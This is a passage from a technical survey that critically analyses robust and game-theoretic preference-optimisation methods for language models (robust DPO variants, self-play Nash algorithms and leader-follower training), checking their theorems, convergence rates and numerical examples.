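max_π min_{Q : W(Q, P̂_π) ≤ ε} E_{g∼Q}[log σ(g)],

where W is the Wasserstein distance. The headline theorem gives the solution a regret of at most 2ε if the true distribution lies in the ball. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy under the true distribution. Chu and colleagues also claim an advantage over DPO, whose regret they argue grows linearly with the size of the shift.

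The paper's own statements do not support this advantage. (The analysis from here to the end of the next subsection is this report's own.)

The first difficulty is that SGPO without limits on the gaps has the same solutions as DPO. By the paper's Lemma 3.1, the worst case is then the DPO objective minus ε, and subtracting the same constant from every policy's score does not change which policy scores highest. The constant is the same because the slope of log σ(g) is always below 1 but approaches 1 for very negative gaps, so the adversary does most damage by moving a tiny share of comparisons a very long way. With ε = 0.1 and comparisons that have a gap of 2, moving 1% of them down by 10 lowers the average by 0.079, and moving 0.1% of them down by 100 lowers it by 0.098. As the share shrinks and the distance grows, the reduction approaches 0.1 for every policy.

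The Follower also never reaches the limit. For any distribution it picks, a slightly more extreme one does more damage, so it has no best response. A Stackelberg equilibrium requires a best response, so it exists only if the gaps are bounded.

The regret bound in Theorem 2.4 has a different problem, which is that it is trivially true when read literally. The paper measures performance as the average of log σ(g) under a given distribution of gaps g. Once that distribution is fixed, performance no longer depends on the policy, so every policy has zero regret.

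A natural repair is to fix the distribution of comparisons instead and let each policy imply its own gaps. Let J(π) be the average of log σ(g) under the true comparisons and Ĵ(π) the same average on the recorded ones. If the two gap distributions are within ε of each other for every policy, then J and Ĵ differ by at most ε, because log σ has a slope of at most 1. Let π̂ maximise Ĵ and π* maximise J. Then

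J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π*) − ε ≥ J(π*) − 2ε.

This is the 2ε bound, except that the DPO policy maximises Ĵ. The argument does not depend on the game, so DPO has the same guarantee.

The repaired condition is also stricter than it looks, because it must hold for every policy and ε is measured in units of the policy's gaps. Suppose the recorded labels all agree with a policy and the true labels differ on 5% of comparisons. The two gap distributions are 0.05 apart if the policy's gaps are all 0.5, but 1.0 apart if its gaps are all 10. The same corruption can therefore lie inside the ball for a policy with small gaps and far outside it for one with large gaps.

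A small distance between gap distributions does not even imply similar labels. For example, suppose a policy ranks A above B and C above D, each with a gap of 2. One dataset labels A better than B and D better than C, and another reverses both labels. Both datasets give gaps of 2 and −2, so the distance between their gap distributions is zero although every label differs.

The comparison with DPO also wrongly assigns SGPO a regret of 2ε when the true distribution is further than ε from the data, where DPO's regret may be large. Theorem 2.4 gives that figure only for distributions within ε of the data. For a shift of size δ, the repaired argument bounds the regret of both methods by 2δ.

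The bound on the loss still holds. For a fixed policy, moving the gap distribution by ε lowers the average of log σ(g) by at most ε. This is a worst-case guarantee on the training objective, but it also holds for a DPO policy.

### How SSAPO changes the problem

The algorithm that Chu and colleagues implement, Stackelberg Self-Annotated Preference Optimization (SSAPO), solves a restricted version of the problem. It limits the range of gaps the adversary can choose and turns the adversary's choice into weights on the annotations. With these limits, the objective no longer equals the DPO objective minus a constant.

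To see the effect of a limit alone, suppose no gap may fall below −2, and take four equally weighted comparisons with gaps of −1, 0, 2 and 4. The adversary can no longer push a few comparisons towards minus infinity. Because log σ is concave, the adversary does best by moving comparisons all the way to −2, starting with the closest, where each unit of distance lowers log σ the most. With ε = 0.5, it moves all of the first comparison and half the weight of the second. The average of log σ falls by 0.38 instead of 0.5, and the fall now depends on the policy.

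| Gap of the comparison | Weight in the DPO gradient | Weight with gaps limited to −2 or above |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In this example, the limited adversary gives more training weight to the comparison that the policy ranks as a tie. Whether this helps depends on the data, and the theorems for the unrestricted game do not establish that it does. The repaired regret argument does not establish it either, because it covers only the maximiser of Ĵ, not a policy trained on different weights.

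SSAPO also changes the centre of the ball. It starts from 2,000 human comparisons and has the policy label new prompts in each round, so the ball is centred mostly on the model's own judgements. Chu and colleagues present the bound as formal robustness to noise in this self-annotation, but it would apply only if the self-labelled gaps stayed within ε of those that human labels would give. The optimisation does not ensure this, and any bias carried from one round to the next also moves the centre. The strong win rates they report are evidence of how well SSAPO performs but do not test the bound.

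### When prompts, responses and labels shift together

Xu and colleagues place the ball around the joint distribution of the prompt, the two responses and the label, so the adversary may change any of them. Their two methods, Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) and Kullback-Leibler DPO (KLDPO), differ only in the distance they use. The labels at the centre of the ball still follow a Bradley-Terry model, but the adversary's labels need not, since it may shift them on each pair separately.

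Their theorems assume log-linear policies, in which a response's probability is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), where ψ is a fixed list of features and θ the trained parameters. They also assume coverage, meaning that under every distribution in the ball, the two responses' features differ enough in every direction to determine every component of θ. This limits the ball's radius, because a large enough Wasserstein ball contains a distribution in which the two responses are always identical, and comparing identical responses gives no information about θ.

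Under these assumptions, the parameters trained on n comparisons approach those of the exact robust solution, and the bound on their distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4). For ordinary DPO, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data for the robust method, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could improve the n^(−1/4) rate.

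The constants in these bounds are large. With a KL weight of 0.1, parameter vectors of length at most 1, a coverage constant of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the WDPO bound on the squared distance falls below 4 only after about 2.7 billion comparisons. The squared distance between two such vectors can never exceed 4, so with fewer comparisons the bound is uninformative. The KLDPO bound contains a further constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

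These theorems show that a finite dataset leads to nearly the same robust policy as an unlimited one, but they do not show that the ball contains future users' preferences or how large its radius would need to be to contain them.

The practical versions of WDPO and KLDPO solve approximations. WDPO adds a penalty equal to the radius times a measure of how fast the loss changes with its input. The result that justifies this penalty covers a radius that shrinks like 1/√n, so it suits sampling error but not a lasting difference between annotators and users. KLDPO weights comparison i in proportion to exp(ℓ_i/c), where ℓ_i is the comparison's loss and c is a constant that the developer sets instead of the radius.

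This weighting can conflict with robustness to wrong labels. If the policy correctly ranks every pair with a gap of 2 but 5% of the labels are wrong, the wrongly labelled comparisons have a loss of 2.13 and the others 0.13. With c = 1, each wrong label gets 7.4 times the weight of a correct one, and the wrong labels' share of the total weight rises from 5% to 28%. Xu and colleagues also ran KLDPO with c = 0.005. By the formula, a loss difference of 0.05 multiplies a comparison's weight by about 22,000 at that setting.

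The guarantee still holds in this example. The correctly labelled data are at a KL divergence of 0.05 from the recorded data, so even a small ball contains them. But the policy trains on the worst distribution in the ball, which has more wrong labels than the recorded data. When the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss bounds the true loss from above, but a policy trained to minimize that bound may do worse on the true distribution than plain DPO.

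### When only prompts shift

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) addresses a narrower threat, in which users' prompts differ from those in the training data. It uses total-variation balls to make both steps of RLHF robust. The first step fits a reward against the worst distribution of comparisons, and the second trains the policy against the worst distribution of prompts, with the fitted reward held fixed. The paper also gives a robust version of DPO.

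In the second step, the adversary can select prompts on which the policy scores badly under the fitted reward, but cannot change the reward. If the reward overvalues confident medical answers, a policy that gives such answers scores well on medical prompts, so the adversary has no reason to select those prompts.

For rewards that are linear in known features, Mandal and colleagues prove that their algorithm comes within any chosen error of the smallest worst-case loss. The numbers of training steps and comparisons per step both grow roughly with the inverse square of that error. For log-linear policies, they prove last-iterate convergence. That proof requires every prompt to have at least some fixed probability ν in the training distribution, which limits the number of prompts to 1/ν and makes the result better suited to a small set of prompts than to open-ended conversation. Their language-model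 experiments also replace the policy update they analysed with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that the theorem does not cover.

The implemented reward step does not match the stated threat, because it reweights whole comparisons in a small batch, including their responses and labels as well as their prompts. Under total variation, the worst reweighting adds weight ρ to the comparison with the highest loss and takes it from those with the lowest. At ρ = 0.2, one comparison therefore has more than a fifth of the weight in its batch, however large the batch is. That comparison may represent a neglected kind of prompt, or it may be mislabeled.

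### When only labels shift

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that guarding against every distribution in a ball around the whole data distribution is too cautious, because the adversary can put weight on prompts and responses that hardly ever occur. Developers control how they collect prompts and generate responses, and uncertainty about these shrinks as the data grow, whereas uncertainty about what people prefer remains. The argument is sound for sampling error but does not cover a product whose users ask new kinds of question.

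Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore holds prompts and responses fixed and lets only the labels shift. It needs an estimate q of the probability that annotators prefer the first response to the second. For each pair separately, the adversary may choose any probability p with

(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q).

DPO-PRO considers every preference probability p within a chi-squared divergence ball, which is an interval. The loss is linear in p, so the worst case lies at one end of the interval, and DPO-PRO computes it exactly. Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting loss equals the DPO loss plus a penalty on confident predictions about pairs on which annotators disagree. They also show that the gradient is unbiased. These results do not require a log-linear policy, but they do not bound performance in deployment.

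If the policy can set the gap on each pair freely, the penalty shrinks the gap toward zero. Ordinary DPO chooses the gap g for which σ(g) = q. When q is above one half, the robust version replaces q with the lower end of the interval, q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or sets the gap to zero if the interval includes one half. With ρ = 0.1, a 70% majority is treated as 55.5%, and the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.22. At this ρ, majorities below about 65% are treated as ties, and the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for those pairs.

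The interval narrows as q approaches 0 or 1. If each pair has a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, the interval is a single point, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO, with no added protection. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging several votes, asking a language model for a probability, or replacing labels of 1 and 0 with 1 − e and e for a small e. Averaging reveals disagreement among annotators but not a mistake they all make, so the method protects least when the labels are unanimous and wrong.

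### When groups, prompts and labels shift separately

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines the narrower threats. It divides the data into known groups, such as user populations. The adversary can change each group's share of the data, shift the prompts within a group, and alter the label probabilities for each response pair, with a separate radius limiting each type of change. The response pairs stay fixed because the dataset already contains them.

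With Wasserstein distances, each of the adversary's powers becomes a recognisable term in the loss. For group shares, the distance reduces to total variation, and the adversary moves weight to the groups with the highest loss. For prompts, it perturbs the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. For labels, it may flip each one with probability up to ρ_S, which adds ρ_S·g to the loss whenever the gap g is positive. If the policy could set each gap freely, the loss would be lowest at σ(g) = 1 − ρ_S, which is a gap of 2.2 when ρ_S = 0.1. Ordinary DPO would keep raising the gap on a pair with a single label. Unlike DPO-PRO, the method therefore protects against wrong yes-or-no labels without smoothing.

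The adversary chooses its three shifts independently, so it can apply all of them in full at once. Jian and Yang value the separate radii because they allow flexible control, but a developer with five groups has to choose eleven radii, one for the group shares and two for each group. If real shifts rarely occur together, the combined set is larger than necessary.

The theorem again assumes log-linear policies and coverage. It shows that the trained parameters approach the robust optimum at a rate of about n_min^(−1/4), where n_min is the number of comparisons from the smallest group. Ten million comparisons from one group do not tighten the bound if another group supplies only 500. The theorem also treats the penalty for perturbing prompts as a fixed constant. If the prompt radius were fixed instead, training would have to find the penalty.

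| Method | What may shift | What stays fixed | Assumed policy class | What the theory establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGPO | The distribution of reward gaps | The form of the DPO loss | None for the bound on the loss | A shift of ε costs at most ε in the objective, for DPO as well |
| WDPO and KLDPO | Prompts, responses and labels together | Nothing, within the radius | Log-linear | Parameters approach the robust optimum at rate n^(−1/4) |
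| Total-variation RLHF and DPO | Prompts in the stated aim; whole comparisons in the reward step | The fitted reward, in the policy step | Log-linear, with linear rewards | Training approaches the robust optimum |
| DPO-PRO | The label probability of each pair | Prompts and responses | None | An exact worst case and an unbiased gradient |
| TPO | Group shares, prompts and labels | Response pairs | Log-linear | Parameters approach the robust optimum at rate n_min^(−1/4) |

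### Why a ball around biased data can miss the truth

Every method in the table assumes that the unknown true distribution lies in the ambiguity set, an assumption that Jian and Yang state explicitly. Sampling theory can justify it when the only problem is that the sample is finite, and the radius of the set can then shrink as the data grow.

Collecting more votes from the same annotators reduces sampling error but not bias. Suppose 98% of annotators prefer a confident but wrong medical answer, while only 20% of well-informed users would. More votes from these annotators move the centre of the ball closer to 98%. If the developer reduces the radius to match the smaller sampling error, the ball will exclude the true value of 20%, even if the larger ball contained it.

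The alternative is to make the radius large enough to cover the bias. For DPO-PRO's chi-squared ball, this requires ρ = (0.78)²/(0.98 × 0.02), or about 31. At that radius, the interval for every pair with a majority below 99.2% includes one half, so almost none of the preferences in the dataset affect training.

A single radius for the whole dataset can be smaller. If medical questions make up 5% of the prompts and the rest of the data are correct, the total-variation distance to the true distribution is 0.05 × 0.78 = 0.039, so a ball of radius 0.04 contains it. But that ball also lets the adversary shift the labels on any other 5% of prompts by the same amount. Because the radius doesn't specify where the bias is, the method has to be cautious where the labels are right as well as where they are wrong.

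Even then, robust training does not correct the medical answer. A ball centred on the recorded preference contains the opposite preference only if it also contains a tie. If the policy can set each gap freely, its best response to such a ball is to favour neither answer, because the data still favour the wrong one. Choosing the right answer requires information from outside the dataset, such as labels from doctors.

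A ball that contains the true preferences does not correct a wrong functional form either. With exact data from the five annotators described earlier, DPO ranks A first although a majority prefers C. The robust versions also rank A first when the radius is small enough, because the fit then changes only slightly, even though the true preferences are at the centre of the ball.

### What a large radius costs

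Mandal and colleagues measured this cost by training reward models based on Gemma-2B at several radii and testing them on RewardBench.

| Radius in total variation | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on hard chat pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 | 45.0 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 44.3 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 42.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 33.5 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 33.6 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 32.3 |

The best radius raised the average score by 0.6 points, about as much as the standard errors of the two averages (0.4 and 0.5). Doubling that radius lowered the average by almost 12 points. Mandal and colleagues attribute the drop to the very large class of shifts the model must then withstand. Their batch-level adversary probably contributes too, since one comparison per batch supplies more than 40% of the training signal at a radius of 0.4 and all of it at 1.0. The standard error also rose, from 0.4 points to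 8.7 at the largest radius, so results varied much more between training runs.

Robust DPO in the same paper behaved differently. On held-out data of the kind used in training, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.5% as the radius increased to 1.0. On two other test sets, an intermediate radius worked best, 0.8 for HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and 0.4 for MT-Bench (multi-turn questions). This pattern suggests that the radius also acts as an ordinary training setting, which changes how strongly the model fits difficult comparisons. If it only protected against shift, a large radius should lower accuracy on familiar data and raise it on unfamiliar data. A radius that does well on a benchmark therefore does not estimate how far future users' preferences will move.

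In theory, the robust policy's worst-case loss never exceeds 0.693, however large the radius, because the reference policy has that loss under every distribution. If 80% of annotators agree on a pair and the adversary may change that share by 30 points or more, no policy has a lower worst-case loss on the pair than the reference policy, and the robust solution keeps the reference model's relative probabilities. The guarantee then covers a very wide range of preferences, but the model has learned nothing from the comparisons.

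A developer who can collect some comparisons from actual users could measure the radius instead of guessing it, using conformal prediction, a general method for setting thresholds from held-out cases. For example, the developer could compute how far each of 99 users' preferences lie from the training data and use the 95th smallest distance as the radius. Another user from the same population would then fall inside the ball with probability at least 95%. This guarantee holds for any distribution of tastes, but only if the new user is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that the order of the 100 users carries no information. It fails for a new market or for tastes that have changed since the measurement. The method also needs many comparisons per user, because estimation error in each distance inflates the radius.

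## Whether training reaches the equilibrium

A guarantee about an equilibrium helps users only if training gets close to it. Training produces a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, …, and developers usually deploy the last one. To isolate this problem, we hold the estimated preference function fixed. We write γ for the step size of an update, since η already stands for the preference error.

### Two self-play algorithms

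In each round of Swamy and colleagues' SPO algorithm, the current model generates several responses to a prompt, and a preference model compares every pair. A response's reward is the share of the other responses it beats, so one that beats two of three gets 0.67. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then raises the average reward, and the next round starts from the new model. The same response gets a lower reward once the model's other responses improve.

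For a single prompt, the idealised version of this procedure is the multiplicative-weights update, also called Hedge:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(γ p(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t.

It raises or lowers each response's probability according to its win rate against the current model. As with DPO, the normalising constant Z_t is intractable to compute for a language model.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turn the update into a regression, which they call SPPO. Taking logarithms gives log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = γ p(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t. SPPO samples responses from π_t, estimates each one's win rate p̂(y ≻ π_t) from comparisons with other samples, and minimises

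E_{y∼π_t} [ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − γ (p̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2) ]².

The 1/2 comes from replacing log Z_t with γ/2. A policy wins half the time against itself, so log Z_t lies between γ/2 and γ/2 + γ²/8, and the replacement is accurate when γ is small. With γ = 1, a response that wins 70% of its comparisons becomes about 1.22 times as likely.

Other methods remove the normalizing factor Z_t by subtracting the equations for two responses. Wu and colleagues object that the resulting loss controls only the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so a model can reduce the loss while making the preferred response less likely. Their method, SPPO, instead sets a separate target for each response.

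### Why the average policy converges

Take any rival policy π'. The multiplicative-weights update implies

KL(π' ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π' ‖ π_t) − γ p(π' ≻ π_t) + log Z_t.

If the rival beats the current policy by a clear margin, the update moves the policy towards the rival, and this cannot go on for ever because a divergence is never negative. Using the upper limit on log Z_t and adding up T rounds gives, for the average policy π̄,

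p(π̄ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 − KL(π' ‖ π_1)/(γT) − γ/8.

If the rival is at most K nats from the starting policy, the best step size is γ = √(8K/T), and the shortfall from one half is at most √(K/(2T)), which is the O(1/√T) guarantee. This bound falls to 0.05 after about 920 rounds if the starting policy is uniform over 100 responses, and after 60,000 rounds if the rival is 300 nats away.

Swamy and colleagues prove the result for any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose total loss over T rounds exceeds the best fixed policy's by an amount Reg(T) that grows more slowly than T. With payoffs from −1 to 1, the average policy is a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate equilibrium. The main proof assumes that the learner observes the whole loss function in each round, and an extension covers a learner that observes only single comparisons. Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate when a reward function explains the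 preferences.

The average policy is hard to deploy. A single network usually cannot reproduce it, so deployment requires storing all T models and picking one at random for each response.

Practical training also stops far too early for the bound to apply. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* compares language models after three rounds (T = 3). At that point, the shortfall √(K/6) exceeds one half for any rival answer that the starting model gives less than 22% of the time. The step sizes are also much larger than the theory allows. The paper's default for INPO, a related self-play method, is γ = 133, which makes the term γ/8 alone about 17.

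### Why the final model can keep rotating

The same identity shows what happens to the last policy. Suppose the Nash policy π° uses every response, as it does in a three-way cycle. Every response then ties with it, so p(π° ≻ π_t) = 1/2 and

KL(π° ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π° ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − γ/2 ≥ 0.

The policy never gets closer to equilibrium, and it moves away whenever the responses it uses have different win rates.

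Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, and the current model answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. C wins 62% of the time against this model, so training shifts towards C. Once C is common, B does best, and after that A again. If training starts near the uniform equilibrium with γ = 1, a full cycle takes about 65 updates, and the distance from equilibrium grows by about 35% per cycle. The average model over these cycles stays close to uniform, but the last model depends on when training stops. As the last model gets closer to always giving the same response, its guaranteed win rate falls from 1/2 towards 1/3.

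Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. The spiral requires a cycle in the preferences. If one response beats every other by a majority, multiplicative weights with small enough steps converges to always giving that response.

### How a penalty stops the rotation

KL regularisation pulls the policy inward at every step. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, first mixes the current policy with the reference,

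π_t^mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−γτ) π_ref(y)^(γτ),

and then applies multiplicative weights to the mixture, with the mixture as the opponent. Let K_t be the divergence KL(π* ‖ π_t) from the regularised equilibrium π*. Applying the identity to the mixture, and using the fact that π* has a penalised payoff of at least 1/2 against it, gives

K_{t+1} ≤ (1 − γτ) K_t + γ²/8.

At each step, the penalty removes a fraction γτ of the distance to the equilibrium, and the rotation adds at most γ²/8. With a constant step size γ, the last policy settles within γ/(8τ) of the equilibrium. If the step size shrinks as 2/(τ(t + 2)), the distance K_T after T steps is at most 1/(2τ²(T + 1)), so the last policy converges at a rate of 1/T.

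Magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games, converges faster. It includes the penalty in each update:

π_{t+1} = argmax_π { γ [p(π ≻ π_t) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)] − KL(π ‖ π_t) }.

For γ ≤ τ, the divergence K_t shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + γτ in every round. This is called linear convergence because the logarithm of the error falls linearly with the number of rounds. At these step sizes, the two KL terms are large enough to cancel the outward push, which depends on how far the policy moves in one step.

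Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, extend this update to other penalties by adding λR(π, π_ref) to the SPPO loss, where R measures distance from the reference policy. They prove last-iterate convergence, without stating a rate, for penalties at least as strongly curved as the entropy function. Of the penalties they tested, only the forward divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π) used alone fails this condition. This penalty tended to shorten responses, so they combined it with the usual KL penalty, and the combination satisfies the condition.

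The proof has two repairable flaws. First, it treats the gradient of the payoff as constant, although the gradient changes with the opponent. The property the proof needs still holds because of antisymmetry. Second, the update as printed multiplies the payoff, but not the penalty, by the step size, so its fixed point is the equilibrium for a penalty weight of τ/γ, not τ. For the loss used in training, the corresponding weight is λ/(2γ). Changing the step size therefore also changes the equilibrium.

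Pásztor and colleagues cite extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) as an example of a method with a strong last-iterate guarantee. EGPO first computes the policy that the current update would produce, then updates the original policy against that predicted opponent. This cancels most of the rotation and allows much larger steps. For τ ≤ 1/2 and γ ≤ 1, the extragradient update gives K_{t+1} ≤ (1 − γτ)K_t.

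A divergence of K_t changes the win rate against any rival by at most √(K_t/2). The table shows how many exact updates are enough to bring this bound below 0.05 when training starts from the reference policy. The counts come from the inequalities above, so they are upper limits on the updates needed, and the papers' own constants may differ.

| Update | Bound on the final divergence | Updates at τ = 0.1 | Updates at τ = 0.001 |
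|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, shrinking steps | 1/(2τ²(T + 1)) | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Magnetic mirror descent, γ = τ | K_0 (1 + τ²)^(−T) | 700 | 11.5 million |
| Extragradient, γ = 1 | K_0 (1 − τ)^T | 66 | 11,500 |

### How far the regularised equilibrium is from the Nash policy

All three updates in the table converge to the regularised equilibrium. This policy can be far from the unregularised Nash policy even when its worst-case win rate is nearly as good. For example, if 52% of people prefer A to B, the Nash policy always answers A. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the regularised policy answers A only 55% of the time, but it wins 49.1% of comparisons with a rival that always answers A.

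With 100 responses and a uniform reference, the earlier bound puts the regularised policy's win rate at most 0.46 below one half when τ = 0.1, and at most 0.005 below when τ = 0.001. A small penalty therefore gives a better equilibrium, but training takes longer to reach it.

Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) avoids this trade-off by replacing the reference policy with the current model from time to time. Suppose each stage reaches its regularised equilibrium π* before the replacement. Any unregularised Nash policy π° wins at least half the time against π*, and combining this with the equilibrium condition gives

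KL(π° ‖ π*) ≤ KL(π° ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

Each stage of MPO brings the model closer to the Nash policy, and repeated stages converge to an unregularised equilibrium of the estimated preferences even though τ stays fixed. After k stages, the average of the stage policies has a win rate of at least 1/2 − τ KL(π' ‖ π_0)/k against any rival π', where π_0 is the first reference policy. The moving reference makes this convergence possible, but it also lets the policy move away from the responses that annotators compared, to ones where the estimated preferences may be least accurate.

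### Training a Leader and a Follower

Pásztor and colleagues train their Leader and Follower with StackelbergGDA, a form of gradient descent-ascent. In each round, the algorithm moves the Leader's probabilities up the gradient of the payoff and the Follower's down it, then projects both back onto the set of valid probabilities. The Follower has the larger learning rate, so that it is already close to its best reply when the Leader responds to it. In their main experiment, a Follower learning rate five times the Leader's worked best.

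The guarantee again covers only the average of the policies, and reaching an error of ε takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². There are two obstacles to a last-iterate guarantee. The gradient of the KL penalty is unbounded as a probability approaches zero, and the Follower's penalty after response y is multiplied by the Leader's probability of giving y, so its curvature vanishes for responses that the Leader rarely gives. Pásztor and colleagues instead attribute the lack of a last-iterate guarantee to the KL penalty not being strongly convex in ordinary Euclidean distance. However, the penalty is strongly convex in the probabilities, because its second derivative with respect to each probability π(y) is 1/π(y), which is at least 1.

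Formenti and colleagues get around both obstacles with Stackelberg Mirror Descent-Ascent (SMIDA), which updates logarithms of probabilities. Their Leader minimises a payoff u(y, y') that the Follower maximises. Setting u = p(y' ≻ y) gives the preference game. Each round has three steps:

1. For every response y, compute the Follower's current penalised payoff, r̂_t(y) = E_{y'∼ω_t}[u(y, y')] − τ_F KL(ω_t(· | y) ‖ ω_ref(· | y)).
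2. Update the Leader: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−γ_Lτ_L) π_ref(y)^(γ_Lτ_L) exp(−γ_L r̂_t(y)).
3. Update the Follower after every y: ω_{t+1}(y' | y) ∝ ω_t(y' | y)^(1−γ_Fτ_F) ω_ref(y' | y)^(γ_Fτ_F) exp(γ_F u(y, y')).

The Follower's update does not depend on the Leader's policy, because the best reply to a given y is the same however often the Leader gives y. The Follower's problem is therefore stationary, whereas a self-play model faces an opponent that changes every round. Each round multiplies the difference between log ω_t and log ω* by exactly 1 − γ_Fτ_F, apart from a normalising constant. The error in the Leader's values is τ_F KL(ω_t ‖ ω*), so it disappears at the same rate.

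Formenti and colleagues require 0 < γ_Lτ_L < γ_Fτ_F ≤ 1. If D is the range of the payoff and c = γ_Fτ_F/(γ_Lτ_L), the Leader's divergence from equilibrium after t rounds is at most

(1 − γ_Lτ_L)^t · (D/τ_L) · c/(c − 1).

With γ_Lτ_L = 0.1 and γ_Fτ_F = 0.5, it takes 75 rounds to bring the effect on win rates below 0.05 when both penalty weights are 0.1, and 118 rounds when both are 0.001. Over the same range, the extragradient count for the Nash game rose from 66 to 11,500.

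The Leader would still converge if it had the larger learning rate, but at the Follower's speed.

The proof also covers an easier problem than "linear convergence" suggests. With γ_Fτ_F = 1, the Follower reaches its exact equilibrium in one update, and a Leader with γ_Lτ_L = 1 would reach its equilibrium in the next update. For a table of probabilities, the closed-form solution given earlier can be computed without repeated training. SMIDA is more useful as a template for neural networks, where nobody can compute that solution.

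### Adding up the errors

To combine the training error with the error in the preferences, we need a precise definition of the duality gap. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* defines it as

g = max_π₁ J(π₁, π) − min_π₂ J(π, π₂),

where J is the penalised payoff. Antisymmetry makes the first term equal to one minus the second, so the policy's worst-case payoff is exactly 1/2 − g/2. This is where the g/2 comes from in the win-rate bound given earlier for training without a KL penalty, 1/2 − η − g/2.

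Subtracting the whole of g would also give a valid bound, but a looser one than necessary, because g sums what both players can gain. It would be the right amount to subtract if g were only what a rival can gain against the trained policy. A penalty adds τ[KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π' ‖ π_ref)] to the guaranteed win rate. With g = 0.04, η = 0.05, τ = 0.001, a trained policy 20 nats from the reference and a rival 100 nats from it, the guaranteed win rate is 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.02 − 0.08 = 0.35, where 0.02 is g/2.

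The factor of one half does not apply in the leader-follower game, because the players are not symmetric and the whole gap g can come from the Leader. Without penalties, the Leader's true floor against a rival that reads its response is at least v − η − g, where v is the best floor the Leader can achieve under the estimate.

Measuring g for a language model is a hard optimisation problem because the definition requires the best possible rival. Training a rival gives only a lower bound on g. If a rival wins 53% of the time under the estimated preferences, the unpenalised gap is at least 0.06, but failing to find such a rival does not show that the gap is small.

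### From tables to language models

The convergence proofs above assume that the algorithm can change each response's probability freely. The payoff is linear in those probabilities but not in the weights of a neural network. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, and a policy that chooses between them picks A with probability 0.0001. Multiplicative weights with step size γ raises the log-odds of A by 0.2γ, however rare A is. An ordinary gradient step on the log-odds raises them by only 0.00002γ, because the gradient is proportional to the probability of A. In a large network, an update that improves one answer also changes other answers to the same prompt and to different prompts.

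In practice, Formenti and colleagues found that their neural version of SMIDA was very sensitive to both learning rates and often became unstable, even when they gradually raised the rates at the start of training. They stabilised it by also gradually raising the ratio between the two rates from one. The proof gives no reason why this should be necessary.

Sampling also introduces error. SPPO estimates win rates from a few comparisons, and five yes-or-no comparisons give a standard error of up to 0.22. Responses that the model never samples get no direct update. Nash-MD's mixture policy needs a normalising constant over whole responses. Wu and colleagues note that the practical version instead mixes the two models one token at a time, which gives a different distribution. RSPO's link between its loss and the proven update assumes that the model being trained produces nearly the same responses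 as the model that generated the round's data. The two models match exactly only before the first gradient step of a round.

Some proofs allow for sampled comparisons, including the extension by Swamy and colleagues. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* also gives such a proof for its exploration method, ENPO, but the proof requires a finite set of policies and exact minimisation over that set. ENPO returns either a policy chosen at random from all rounds or the one with the smallest duality gap. Round t uses t²(t + 1) comparisons, which is about a billion in the thousandth round. A variant keeps the sum of the duality gaps to the order of log T, but it assumes an oracle that solves a minimax problem in every round, which self-play was supposed to make unnecessary.

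Using one network for both roles is harmless in self-play because the two players are identical. In StackelbergGDA, it breaks the separation between Leader and Follower on which the theory depends. An update that improves the Follower's replies also changes the Leader's answers, and the two learning rates become weights on two parts of one loss, so a ratio of five gives the Follower's part five times the weight of the Leader's. The loss that Pásztor and colleagues print also subtracts the Follower's penalty where the game requires adding it, and uses the likelihood ratio instead of its logarithm. Code that followed the printed formula would reward the Follower for moving away from its reference policy.

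## Games in which the evaluator is a player or a target

The convergence results above assume that the estimated preferences stay fixed. But many developers run RLHF in rounds, in which the policy generates new responses, annotators compare them, and the developer retrains the reward model before training the policy again. The policy can exploit the current reward model's errors, and its responses also affect which errors the next reward model will have. A guarantee for a fixed preference function covers neither effect.

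### A reward model that follows the policy

Makar-Limanov and colleagues described this loop as a leader-follower game in 2024, in a method called STA-RLHF. The Leader is the policy, with parameters θ, and the Follower is the reward model, with parameters φ:

max_θ J(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) minimises L(θ, φ).

J is the policy's average reward under r_φ minus the usual KL penalty. L is the reward model's average prediction error on responses drawn from the policy.

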